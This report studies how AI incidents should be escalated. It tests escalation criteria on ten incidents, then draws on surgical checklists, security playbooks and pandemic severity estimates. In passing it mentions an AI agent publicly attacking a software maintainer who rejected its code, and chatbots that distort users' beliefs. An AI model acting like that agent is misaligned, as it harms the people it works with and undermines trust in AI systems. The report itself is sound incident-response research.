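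For criterion 7, assessors estimate how much of the damage is permanent, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). They give separate estimates for stopping the harm, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and repairing the effects on society. They can make the first estimate within hours, but the last may take years. The initial decision therefore uses the worst value that the early evidence allows, and assessors revise that value later.

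This rule for provisional severity errs high on purpose. It would help the retailer on the first day, because leaked addresses would score close to 1 and wrongly refused refunds close to 0. It would help less with an agent that has behaved strangely for unknown reasons, because early evidence rules out very little and nearly every such case would start near 1.

### Results for ten incidents

The criteria produced five escalations, two alerts and three discards.

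| Incident | Outcome | Deciding criterion |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Anthropic's coding agent for espionage | Escalate | 5b, severity |
| Users of xAI's chatbot Grok make sexualised images of real people | Escalate | 6, spread |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | 6, spread |
| Russian military intelligence funds an influence campaign with AI-written fake news | Escalate | 5b, severity, after grouping |
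| A linked network plants disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | 5b, severity, after grouping |
| The agent platform Moltbook exposes its database | Alert | 8, near miss |
| An AI agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its code | Alert | 8, near miss |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India | Discard | 1, cause |
| Military AI selects targets in Gaza | Discard | 2, scope |
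| A school shooter's earlier chatbot conversations | Discard | 1, cause |

The criteria worked best on incidents with a clear beginning, severe harm and a traceable role for AI. The espionage case was easy to rate at level 4 because the hackers targeted critical infrastructure in several countries, and Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. But Anthropic also developed the model, investigated the attack and published the account, so outsiders couldn't verify the main claims behind the rating.

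Criterion 8 worked well on near misses. Researchers from the company Wiz got into Moltbook's database in less than three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Moltbook secured the database within hours. The actual harm rated 2 or 3, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if criminals had used the tokens. The "near miss" label was itself provisional, because only Moltbook's logs could show whether somebody else had got in first.

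Gomez and colleagues give conflicting accounts of why the espionage case escalated. Their short paper says it triggered immediate escalation. The detailed record in a longer companion paper says it escalated on severity and didn't meet criterion 3, because Anthropic never lost control of the model. In that record, none of the ten incidents met criterion 3 as they happened. Only altered versions did, such as a ricin plot in which an AI model had definitely helped. Criterion 3, which matters most while severity is unknown, has therefore had the least testing.

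### Many small harms

Criterion 4 covers harm that adds up across incidents. Each Grok image might rate only 2 or 3, but the combined harm from thousands of them an hour is more serious. Assessors group incidents that share a technical cause, such as the same model, if they occur within about 30 days of each other. The window is about 60 days for incidents involving the same kind of use, such as companion chatbots, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different companies' models.

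These windows work poorly when evidence arrives late. Suppose three incidents with the same technical cause occur on 1 March, 25 March and 20 April. Each is within 30 days of the one before, so they form one group. If the middle one is discovered only in June, the assessor in April sees two incidents 50 days apart and treats them separately. The Russian campaign had this problem because investigators linked its parts months or years later, and the criteria don't provide for reopening a window. A plan could fix this with little effort by having someone re-run the grouping whenever an old incident is discovered.

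In the first hours, a single company can usually match incidents only by technical cause, because it can't see its competitors' incidents. Three of the four recorded incidents in the Russian cluster left no useful trace in any AI developer's systems. Journalists, intelligence agencies and media auditors found the connection between the incidents.

Grouping also depends on a severity scale that can measure the combined harm, and the test found a serious gap in the scale that Gomez and colleagues borrowed. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The scale defines level 4 by tangible outcomes, and none of its descriptions cover distress or emotional dependence. Gomez and colleagues report that neither the chatbot harms nor the Grok images reached level 4 in any single category. Both scored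 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining scores, and both escalated only because the harm crossed borders.

The companion paper's detailed record nevertheless rates the chatbot harms at 4 overall, citing deaths and hospital admissions. The test's designers therefore placed the same harms on both sides of its most important threshold, and an engineer with an hour to decide is unlikely to be more consistent.

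One obvious fix is to treat three or more level 3 scores as a level 4, but this risks counting the same harm several times, since one humiliating image can score under privacy, civil rights and toxic content. Gomez and colleagues suggest raising the severity when victims are children or otherwise vulnerable. Developers already estimate users' ages and flag signs of mental illness, and could use those signals in severity ratings, although that would give more staff access to very sensitive data.

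### Were the three discards right?

Indian police said they had disrupted a plot to make ricin, and no public evidence showed that the accused, a qualified doctor, had used AI. Under the framework's rule, an assessor who is unsure whether AI was involved should keep the case open and look for evidence. Any ChatGPT history would be with the police or OpenAI. If it showed expert help with the poison, the case would go from being discarded to being escalated immediately. Asking for it takes very little effort, so discarding the case at once was a mistake, even if that would probably have been the final outcome. Gomez and colleagues themselves raise the idea of a "hold for investigation" status.

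The Gaza case had the highest estimated severity of the ten. The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets, with about 20 seconds of human review for each, and critics allege mass civilian casualties. The military disputes this account. Gomez and colleagues defer to existing laws on which fields to exclude, and those laws generally leave out military AI. A civilian AI body could do little about such a case, so it can reasonably decline to lead a response, but it should not close the file. Gomez and colleagues recommend referring such cases elsewhere and keeping a record. Likewise, when an incident at a company belongs to another team, the first team should keep it open until the second confirms that it has taken over.

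In the third case, OpenAI had closed a user's account without alerting the police, and the user later carried out a school shooting in Canada. Discarding this case makes sense for the question the criteria address, because the chatbot was a possible source of warning and, as far as anyone knew, not a cause. But for OpenAI's own response plan, not alerting the police was a possible failure to escalate. A company that copied the eight criteria would filter out such cases at the first step, so it should add a question about whether its staff had a warning they could have acted on.

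### Hindsight and a small sample

The same team wrote the criteria and judged how they performed, often with months of reporting to draw on. Two of the ten cases overlap, because the planted disinformation was part of the Russian campaign. Even if the criteria had been right on ten randomly chosen incidents, their true error rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. These incidents were not random and covered high-risk areas and unusual cases, so the test cannot show how often the criteria would flag trivial incidents.

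For judging response plans, the greatest limitation of the study by Gomez and colleagues is that it lacks a timeline. They set out to consider what evidence was available at different points, but they report one outcome per incident, plus variations in the facts. A test of provisional severity would need the outcome on the first day, after a week and after a month. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might reach different judgements, and they recommend exercises with developers and policymakers as the next step.

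### Four causes of missed incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns, mostly in European and Californian law, that let serious incidents go undetected:

1. Most triggers require confirmed harm, even for dangers such as stolen weights, where the developer can't observe the harm.
2. Assessors consider incidents one at a time, so thousands of small harms never reach a threshold.
3. Some thresholds are impractical to test. An engineer can't search a log for an "infringement of obligations under Union law". California's catastrophic-risk figures are easy to test but so high that a breach causing documented psychological harm to 10,000 users could fall far below them.
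4. Legislators wrote the rules for events with a beginning and an end, which some harms don't have.

Anyone can check the first three against the text of the laws, so the small sample does little to weaken them. The fourth also applies to the eight criteria. Once a chatbot used worldwide is known to cause some psychological harm, the test for cross-border spread is met every day. If assessors escalate every day, people stop paying attention, but if they never escalate, nobody notices when the harm gets worse.

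These failures have a common source. A trigger needs a definition of the harm, and that definition is of little use unless somebody has data to compare with it. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a summary of the work, Gomez and Machado advise working out who can observe which evidence, and when, before choosing escalation points. The retailer, for example, should set its own triggers based on complaints and ask its supplier to notify it of changes to the model.

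### Escalating when the rate of harm changes

For harms that never stop, Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring*. An organisation measures the normal rate of a harm and escalates when the rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. Banks treat fraud this way, expecting some every day and responding when losses go outside an agreed range.

Suppose a developer checks a random sample of 1 million users a week, and 700 of them (0.07%) show signs of a mental-health crisis. Chance alone would typically move that count by about 26 in either direction. A trigger at 780 would seldom fire by accident and would usually catch a rise of 15% or more in the rate. With a sample of 10,000 users, the developer would expect only seven cases, and a trigger with as few false alarms would have to be set at about 16. That trigger would miss a doubling of the rate in most weeks.

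The baseline matters as much as the sample, so a developer should compare each week with a fixed date as well as with the week before. If it looked only at the change from the week before, a steady rise of 2% a week would look like noise, yet the rate would almost triple in a year. Slow rises are a realistic worry. An Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude looked for signs that the chatbot might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

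A trigger based on change cannot show whether the starting rate was acceptable. If 500,000 people a week are already at risk, the rate is a problem even if it stays stable, so a plan also needs an absolute ceiling. The Bank of England similarly requires financial firms to define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable.

AI developers aren't ready to do this together. OpenAI and Anthropic measure overlapping but different things, and have published one-off studies instead of continuous figures. Gomez and colleagues want common categories of harm first, then continuous monitoring, and only then shared tolerances. Until then, each developer is in effect choosing its own baseline. The retailer could start sooner, because it already counts reversed refunds and knows how many to expect in a normal week.

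### Exercises with people

In a tabletop exercise, a small group talks through a scenario under time pressure. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, 2026) notes that tabletop exercises are much simpler to run than technical exercises on simulated networks, and also suit managers and other less technical staff. But a participant can say "we pause the chatbot" without finding out whether the pause works.

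CISA held the US government's first AI security exercise with industry in June 2024. Over four hours, more than 50 experts from agencies and companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, worked through a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system, focusing on how to share information and coordinate a response. A CISA official said the exercise had helped the agency and the companies learn whom to contact in an incident, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). This result is modest but useful, because even a plan with good triggers fails if its contact details are wrong.

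A second exercise tested a draft of CISA's AI playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It is the clearest known link between an AI exercise and a published plan. However, the agency's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists only the goals and the first scenario, so outsiders can't tell what the exercises changed. Because the playbook is mainly about sharing information, the exercises also provide little evidence of whether responders can judge severity.

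In a 60-minute role-play from In-Q-Tel, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The players have to decide what to do before they know whether the bias affected this video. In-Q-Tel's guidebook gives no results from the sessions, but it recommends that every policy cover when to keep watching an incident and when to intervene. A role-play would be a good way to find out whether staff agree on when to do each.

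In *Responding to the Unknown*, by the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, participants playing US government departments began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. They then learned of signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese breakthrough to artificial general intelligence, each of which made the crisis bigger. A team that trains only on such scenarios will learn that escalating is always right and get no practice at standing down.

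Governments have continued to run exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers facing an AI-related crisis. The sessions were meant to give them practical experience of AI risks. That experience could help a laboratory that needs a quick answer from a government, but the exercises do not test the laboratory's own plan.

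Exercises rarely measure how quickly or accurately people respond. *AI Security Priorities* calls for exercises on model theft, manipulated inputs and corrupted training that test both the companies that make AI systems and those that use them. A design that has so far only been proposed, in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026), would measure judgement directly. Participants would receive evidence in stages and say at each stage how severe the incident is, how confident they are, and what would change their minds. The organisers would then compare three methods of analysis: judging each incident alone, first working out who is responsible, and grouping related behaviour.

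The retailer could adapt it by writing several scenarios with known answers, half of them harmless. Teams with and without the written plan would work through the same evidence, and the organisers would record how quickly each team began containment, each severity estimate and whether the team stood down when it should have. If 50% of teams chose the right response without the plan and 80% did with it, the organisers would need about 40 teams in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference.

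## Experiments and field studies on whether people follow written plans

The retailer could model its experiment on studies in surgery, where researchers have compared teams with and without written plans. Other researchers have watched security staff use playbooks during staged attacks. Surgical teams and security staff both make urgent decisions on partial evidence, so they are a reasonable guide to how staff at an AI company would behave. There is good evidence that a plan helps people who already have the right one in front of them, mixed evidence that people will find the plan and follow it under pressure, and almost no evidence on whether it still helps when their first diagnosis is wrong.

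### Checklists for emergencies in surgery

In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, Arriaga and colleagues (2013) had 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals handle 106 simulated emergencies. These included severe allergic reactions, air bubbles in the bloodstream and cardiac arrest, according to NEJM Clinician. Each team used written checklists in half of its scenarios, chosen at random, and worked from memory in the rest. The teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with the checklists and 23% without them (Becker's ASC, *Study Surgical Checklists Improve Safety in OR Crises*).

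Every team worked both with and without the checklists, so the difference can't come from better teams getting them. This is strong evidence that a plan helps people who have the right one to hand. It is weaker evidence that people would find and follow a plan on an ordinary night, because the teams were in a simulator with the checklists in the room. The trial also counted completed steps, which matter only as far as they save patients.

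Written aids also helped staff in other simulations. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites a trial in a simulated intensive care unit, where staff completed nine key items with a checklist and seven without one. On a simulated surgical ward, staff left out 10% of critical steps with a written aid and 33% without one. One likely reason is that stress interferes with attention and memory.

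*Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, however, reports no significant benefit from checklists in a randomised trial that staged emergencies in primary-care clinics, with staff working in their own rooms. A modest benefit is still possible. Staff started chest compressions promptly with or without a checklist, so there was little to improve. Many teams struggled to ventilate the patient with a bag and mask, and staff used the adrenaline injector wrongly 76% of the time. A checklist can remind a nurse to give adrenaline, but it is a poor way to learn how to use the injector.

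An instruction such as "Roll back to Thursday's version" will not help much if a retailer's head of operations has never ordered a rollback and nobody on duty has ever done one. A company should have staff carry out each containment step on a test system, since a tabletop exercise only requires them to discuss it.

### A checklist that every hospital had to use

In 2009, a World Health Organization study reported that a 19-item surgical checklist cut deaths from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. Hospitals around the world adopted it or a similar checklist. In July 2010, Ontario's health ministry began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used one.

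Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the outcomes of more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced its checklist. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

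The checklists may still have reduced deaths. The best estimate is that the odds of death fell by 9%, but the data fit anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. A true fall of 0.06 percentage points would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 operations in the later period. The study does rule out an effect in ordinary hospitals anywhere near as large as the one in the WHO study.

Arriaga and Urbach can both be right, partly because Arriaga studied crisis checklists and Urbach studied routine ones. *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* explains that a routine checklist confirms the patient's identity and the planned procedure before surgery, while a crisis checklist guides a team through an emergency. Teams forget a lot in an emergency, so a reminder can help a great deal. Before a routine operation there are fewer mistakes to catch, and many of the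 patients who die would have died with or without a checklist.

The other explanation is that many Ontario teams may not have used the checklist properly. By hospitals' own reports, teams used it in at least 98% of operations from the summer of 2010, but Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted those figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014). Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations, although it was mandatory there too.

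A rough calculation shows how much completing the checklist could matter. In three earlier studies, pooled, deaths fell by 43% after hospitals adopted a checklist. If that is the true effect of a completed checklist, a half-finished one does nothing, and Ontario's teams completed theirs as often as the Dutch did, deaths across the province would fall by 0.39 × 43%, or about 17%. That is within the range Urbach and colleagues found, but the data fit a checklist with a weak effect about equally well. Urbach and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies may have exaggerated the benefit, because people often perform better when they know they are being watched. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* still describes the international evidence for the WHO checklist as substantial and robust, so researchers disagree about how much weight to give the Ontario results.

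An AI company that says its staff followed the plan in every incident is offering self-reported evidence, as Ontario's hospitals did. Timestamps would be more reliable. If the plan tells the engineer to save the conversation logs before restarting anything, the company can check the system's records to see whether she did.

### Security staff who missed the alert

Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2022), in *How Ready is Your Ready?*, followed playbooks from the first draft to use in a live security centre. They asked twelve staff at two organisations that had never used playbooks to write two each. One playbook followed the 2012 edition of NIST's incident guidance, and the other followed a flowchart method that US agencies developed with Johns Hopkins University. Both methods were quick, taking 42 and 33 minutes on average. Three outside experts judged 11 of the 24 playbooks not detailed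 enough for real use.

The experts' complaints would apply to many AI plans. Most of the playbooks left out some essential contact information. Several automatically locked user accounts during a password-guessing attack, which could shut out the administrators trying to stop it.

One of the organisations then adopted two of the best-rated playbooks, and a trusted employee staged three attacks without warning.

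| Exercise | Experienced staff | Junior staff |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019, password guessing | Two people noticed within 12 minutes and traced the attack within an hour | One person overlooked the alert 19 times and noticed it after 14 days |
| January 2020, misuse of a valid login | One person finished in 65 minutes | The same person never noticed, and the researchers stopped after 11 days |
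| March 2020, misuse of a valid login, with revised playbooks | Nobody took part | Two people noticed within 5 minutes and finished in 90 and 104 minutes |

The original playbooks were least useful to inexperienced staff, who needed them most. The junior technician had the playbook but didn't know what an alert would look like on the new dashboard. Even after spotting the attack, the technician read through both playbooks to find the right one, because neither was clearly marked and there was no list of contents. A supervisor then rejected three reports for lack of detail. The experienced staff succeeded but mostly credited their own knowledge, and one said that looking at the playbook "just slowed me down".

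Before the third exercise, the staff rewrote the playbooks with click-by-click instructions, bold titles, summaries and a table of contents. They added sheets showing what to report to whom, walked through both scenarios together, and encouraged junior technicians to ask senior ones for help.

It is hard to say which change mattered, since they were all made at once and there was no comparison group. One of the two juniors in March had also done the January exercise. The other had joined only two weeks earlier and was nearly as fast, so practice with the earlier attacks can't be the whole explanation. Stevens and colleagues rightly decline to generalise from a total of five participants.

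The study mainly tested whether people find and follow a plan, and the worst failures came before anyone opened one. The retailer's trigger, five reversed refusals within an hour, has the same weakness if it only changes a colour on a screen. Stevens and colleagues suggest requiring a technician to acknowledge each alert. An alert that nobody acknowledges within ten minutes could go to a second person.

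A year later the organisation had written seven more playbooks and was using them for monthly training, but it had been too busy to run any more exercises. Reading the plans each month keeps them familiar, but it would not reveal that somebody still can't recognise the alert.

### Borrowed playbooks need rewriting

For *Do You Play It by the Books?*, Schlette, Empl and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 1,200 cybersecurity playbooks from 14 public sources, surveyed 147 practitioners and interviewed nine, but did not study people responding to incidents. The submitted version, which appears in Schlette (2023), *Collaborative Security with Cyber Threat Intelligence*, counts 1,221 playbooks, while Empl (2025), in *Incident Response for the Internet of Things*, gives 1,217.

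The median shared playbook had ten steps, and software could carry out about 97% of all steps. Only 5.5% of the steps did anything to stop a threat, such as blocking an address or resetting an account. Most of the others gathered information, updated tickets or controlled the order of the work. These playbooks therefore help a company a lot with investigation but little with containment, which is what an engineer needs first when she doesn't know how bad the incident is.

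Shared playbooks also rarely work without changes, because they refer to tools and ticketing systems that the organisation adopting them may not have. About 40% of the survey's respondents used playbooks from outside their organisation, and all of these respondents had modified them. One interviewee said that shared playbooks "never fit the organizational context". The Coalition for Secure AI's sample playbooks would presumably need similar changes.

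When asked why they had playbooks, 80% of respondents mentioned documentation, 53% automation and 51% compliance. Documentation and compliance are legitimate reasons, but someone who writes a plan for an auditor has little incentive to make it quick to use. Some interviewees described departing from the usual process when an attack hit critical systems. If AI companies do the same, people will follow the written plan in minor incidents and improvise in severe ones. The plan should specify who may abandon it, and that person should note when and why.

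The research shows that having a plan on file is weak evidence that anyone has prepared it for use. It can't show whether organisations with playbooks suffer less harm, because the respondents came through the researchers' professional networks and described their own practice.

### Language models as responders' assistants

An engineer who can't tell which plan to open could ask a language model. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (Sleeba C and Nath, 2026) surveys such tools for police officers, who are often first to arrive after a cyberattack and may know little about computers.

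Sleeba C and Nath asked a DeepSeek model, in five different wordings, whether to turn off a computer that may have ransomware, which is malicious software that encrypts files and demands payment. Three answers were to turn it off and two were to leave it on. The researchers consider an immediate shutdown wrong because it can erase encryption keys and other evidence from the computer's memory. An officer who asked all five questions and followed the majority would have taken the wrong action.

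The five questions illustrate the problem but don't measure an error rate. Official advice also conflicts, with some agencies recommending an immediate shutdown to stop the ransomware spreading and others recommending disconnecting the computer from the network first. The model's answers may have reflected both sides of that disagreement. A written plan at least gives the same answer however the person on duty phrases the question, and somebody chose that answer in advance, when there was time to debate it.

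Sleeba C and Nath also report other researchers' results on one set of benchmarks, where models got 70% to 89% of questions about security knowledge right but succeeded in only 20% to 40% of complex scenarios with many steps. The scenarios covered attack as well as defence, so the failure rate in them is not the error rate for choosing response steps, and newer models would probably do much better. The gap between knowledge and performance is similar to the one in the primary-care clinics, where staff knew that the patient needed adrenaline but misused the injector.

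In another test, teams of models handled simulated incidents. Some teams could look up technical documents or fictional incident reports that a language model had written when they were stuck, and those teams won 20 to 30 percentage points more often. This is similar to people having a plan to hand, and it suggests that an assistant should work from the company's own plans instead of composing advice. But looking things up raises the problem of selection again. Sleeba C and Nath warn that a model can retrieve the wrong passage and answer from it with confidence.

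Researchers found that existing benchmarks mostly use detailed technical prompts, unlike what a frightened non-specialist would type. A company could test its own assistant on more realistic messages by collecting the first ones that staff and customers sent in past incidents, having the assistant choose a plan for each, and counting the errors. If the assistant chose correctly for all 60 of 60 independent messages, the company could be 95% confident that its error rate on similar messages was below about 5%.

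Even a good assistant should not decide whether to take steps that nobody can undo. For those, it could show the exact wording of the approved plan and the name of the person who has to agree.

### When the first diagnosis is wrong

Both attacks in the security exercises had a playbook written for them in advance, so the exercises could not show what happens when someone follows the wrong one. Arriaga's trial came slightly closer, because in one scenario the patient bled heavily and then developed a dangerous heart rhythm, so a team that had started well still had to change course. But a change in the emergency is easier to notice than an early mistake, and the overall 6% figure combines that scenario with the others.

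People seem to write plans as if the first diagnosis will be right. The experts in the study by Stevens and colleagues criticised playbooks that left out steps for checking whether an alert was real. In one playbook, any login to a decoy account counted as a sign of an attack, and there was no step for checking whether an administrator had logged in to keep the account from expiring. Some playbook writers also wanted more room for branches and loops than the methods encouraged.

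How much this matters depends on how badly a wrong plan misleads people, which none of these studies measured. With Arriaga's figures, we can calculate how often teams would have to choose the right checklist for checklists to reduce missed steps on average. If teams that opened the wrong checklist missed 30% of the necessary steps, slightly more than the 23% that teams missed from memory, they would have to choose correctly more than 29% of the time. If they missed 50%, they would have to choose correctly more than 61% of the time.

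The engineer with the leaked address gave her most likely cause a 50% chance. A plan for that cause would leave her better off under the milder assumption but worse off under the harsher one. Opening steps that suit every possible cause avoid this risk, at least until the database log rules some out.

The retailer could test this by adding a few misleading scenarios to its experiment. The first complaint might look like a storage fault, and a log pointing to the chatbot's database access might arrive 20 minutes later. Some teams would have a separate plan for each cause, some the shared opening steps, and some no plan. The organisers would record how many customers' addresses leaked before each team contained the problem, and how long each team took to drop the storage explanation after the log arrived. A team that never opened the log should also count as a failure, since its plan should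 have included that step.

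## Revised severity estimates in influenza pandemics and nuclear accidents

Public-health agencies and nuclear regulators also have to act on first estimates that may be wrong, and they have published dated revisions. Early estimates of severity were much too high in the 2009 influenza pandemic and too low after the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

### How deadly the 2009 virus looked

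In April 2009, laboratories confirmed a new strain of influenza, H1N1, in Mexico and the United States. When the World Health Organization (WHO) consulted the affected countries on 29 April, Mexico reported 7 deaths among 26 confirmed cases, while Canada reported 13 cases, all mild, according to WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), a report by a committee of outside experts. The same day, modellers at Imperial College London told WHO in confidence that the new strain might be about as deadly as the 1957 pandemic virus, or slightly deadlier.

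Later estimates were far lower. The first four rows of the table use counts from the WHO report. The fifth comes from *The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States* (Presanis, De Angelis and colleagues, 2009), and the last from a blood survey in *Risk Factors and Immunity in a Nationally Representative Population*.

| Data | Who counts as a case | Deaths per 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
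| Mexico, 29 April 2009 | Patients with a positive test | 27,000 |
| Mexico, 29 April 2009 | Suspected patients | 5,400 |
| Mexico, 18 May 2009 | Patients with a positive test | 2,200 |
| United States, 18 May 2009 | Patients with a positive test | 98 |
| New York and Milwaukee, spring 2009 | Everyone with symptoms | 48 or 7, depending on the method |
| New Zealand, later blood survey | Everyone infected | 4.5 |

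Most of the fall came from counting more of the mild cases. A fatality rate is deaths divided by cases, and people with a mild fever seldom get a test. Presanis and colleagues note that no large city or country counted its cases accurately once there were more than a few hundred, because the work of testing grows as fast as the epidemic. In Milwaukee, about 3% of confirmed cases were in hospital until 20 May, and then the share jumped to between 6% and 8%. The researchers concluded that the city had begun testing fewer mild cases, but the jump alone would have suggested that the virus was becoming more dangerous.

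In Greece, the estimated fatality rate of the 2009 influenza pandemic depended heavily on which cases were counted. *Fatal cases associated with pandemic influenza A (H1N1) reported in Greece* divides deaths by laboratory-confirmed cases and gives a rate of 0.82%. *Estimating the Disease Burden of 2009 Pandemic Influenza A(H1N1)* uses an estimate of everyone who had symptoms and gives 0.0175%, about 47 times lower.

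Early fatality estimates can also be too low because deaths lag behind cases. Greek patients who died had their first symptoms 16 days earlier on average, so in a growing epidemic some recent patients who will die are still alive. In April 2009 this mattered much less than the missing mild cases, which made estimates too high.

To get around the missing cases, Presanis and colleagues multiplied a chain of proportions. About half of people with symptoms saw a doctor, about 2.9% of those went to hospital, and about 2.7% of hospital patients died. Adding deaths outside hospital gives a death rate of roughly 0.05% among people with symptoms. Their second method divided New York's deaths by the number of people who reported a flu-like illness in a telephone survey, and gave 0.007%. That is probably too low, because about a fifth of New Yorkers had reported such illness in earlier surveys taken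 when little influenza was around. Even at the end of 2009, the two estimates differed by a factor of seven.

The virus was still serious. *Influenza Mortality in the United States, 2009 Pandemic* cites an estimate of 284,500 deaths worldwide, and 87% of the American deaths were among people under 65, who rarely die of seasonal influenza.

### Following a plan for a different virus

WHO and national governments had spent a decade preparing mainly for H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of confirmed patients but rarely spread between people. Planners could hope to stop such a virus near its source with antiviral drugs and quarantine. Most H1N1 patients, by contrast, recovered without hospital care, but the virus reached several countries within days, and on 27 April WHO's emergency committee advised that it could no longer be contained.

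Britain's plan covered a range of pandemics, up to a worst case in which half the population fell ill and 2.5% of those people died, or about 750,000 deaths. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), the official review of the British response, reports 457 known deaths in Britain by March 2010. The response cost £1.2 billion, and Williams (2010) reports that more than half of that went on stockpiles and deals with vaccine makers in anticipation of a pandemic.

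British officials first tested suspected cases, traced their contacts and gave the contacts preventive drugs, then moved to treating patients on 2 July. Some of the people Hine interviewed thought the early measures had kept the public calm and perhaps slowed the virus, but a number thought they had gone on too long. Several said it was hard to switch from a plan written for a worse pandemic. A written condition for ending containment, such as a set number of cases with no known source, would have given officials a reason to stop sooner.

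WHO's own alert system had a different weakness because its phases depended on how far a virus had spread, not on how severe it was. WHO moved from Phase 3 to Phase 5 between 27 and 29 April, and on 11 June it declared Phase 6, the highest, while describing the pandemic's severity as "moderate". Two days earlier, a senior WHO official had tried to explain to reporters that a higher phase would mean wider spread, not more serious illness. His task was harder because WHO's website had said until 4 May that pandemics cause "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Staff then removed the phrase without announcing it, which led critics to suspect that WHO had changed the definition of a pandemic.

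Some vaccine makers also had purchase agreements with governments that took effect when WHO declared Phase 6. The phases measured how far the virus had spread, but the value of the purchases depended largely on how severe the disease was.

The governments that ordered early still had a good case. The first vaccines took five months to arrive, and countries had to order while severity was still very uncertain. The cost-loss rule favours buying protection that costs a small fraction of what a disaster would, even if the disaster is unlikely. But some countries ended up with unused vaccine, partly because planners had expected each person to need two doses and one was enough. Orders that governments could cut as the evidence improved would have kept most of the protection and wasted less money.

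### What the official reviews concluded

Hine called the British response "proportionate and effective". She found that ministers had expected too much of computer models in the early weeks, before there were enough data to make them reliable. She also described a tendency, when information is lacking, to assume the worst case and spend accordingly. As an alternative, she suggested planning for the most likely outcome, watching events closely and changing course if necessary. She wanted ministers to choose between these approaches deliberately.

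Choosing between planning for the worst case and planning for the most likely outcome is too coarse, because caution is easier to justify for some measures than for others. Ordering drugs for the worst case costs some money, while closing every school for months does harm of its own. The most likely outcome is also a poor guide when protection costs little. It would have been better to ask ministers how likely a severe pandemic had to be before they took each step.

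The WHO committee considered the charge that WHO had exaggerated the danger. It found no evidence that drug companies had influenced WHO, and argued that critics should judge officials on what they knew at the time. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals in spring 2009, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. As late as August, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, with a midpoint about five times the eventual estimate.

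It did criticise WHO for having no consistent, measurable way to describe severity, and for using words such as "mild" and "moderate" without defining them. It recommended that WHO:

- simplify the alert system, perhaps to three phases;
- define its terms for severity with numbers, and state how uncertain each estimate is;
- measure the severity of every influenza epidemic, so that staff have practice and a baseline when a pandemic comes.

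Five years after the pandemic, the committee's chair, Harvey Fineberg, said that how to measure severity, and what role it should play in defining a pandemic, still needed to be fully spelled out, according to CIDRAP's *Fineberg*.

### Rating spread and severity separately

In 2007 the United States adopted a Pandemic Severity Index with five categories based on the fatality rate, from below 0.1% to above 2%. That rate is hard to know early in a pandemic. On 18 May 2009, the fatality rate among confirmed cases would have put H1N1 in the highest category in Mexico and the lowest in the United States.

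The Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework has replaced the Pandemic Severity Index. According to *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017), the old index assumed that 30% of the population would fall ill whatever the virus. The new framework uses several measures of spread and clinical severity. Officials rate the two separately and compare the results with past pandemics and ordinary influenza seasons.

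*Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* describes how officials can assess an outbreak twice. In the initial assessment, they place each rating in one of two broad bands, because early data are few and variable. When better data arrive, they make a refined assessment on a finer scale.

The retailer could use this method for its chatbot. On Monday morning the engineer does not know enough to choose between four severity levels, but she can say whether a fault has probably reached many customers or few, and whether it does each of them a lot of harm or a little. Wrong refund refusals are like H1N1 because they affect many people and do little harm to each. Leaking one woman's address to a stranger is closer to bird flu, and a single case justifies a strong response.

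WHO's method, the Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment, adds a third rating. *Transmissibility* is how easily the virus spreads, *seriousness* is how ill it makes people, and *impact* is the burden on hospitals and society. *Implementing the World Health Organization Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment framework* (Pung and Lee, 2019) describes how Singapore applies the method to ordinary influenza. Each week officials collect data from 8 hospitals, 50 clinics and the national laboratory. For transmissibility and seriousness, they set alerts at the 70th and 90th percentiles of the previous two years' data.

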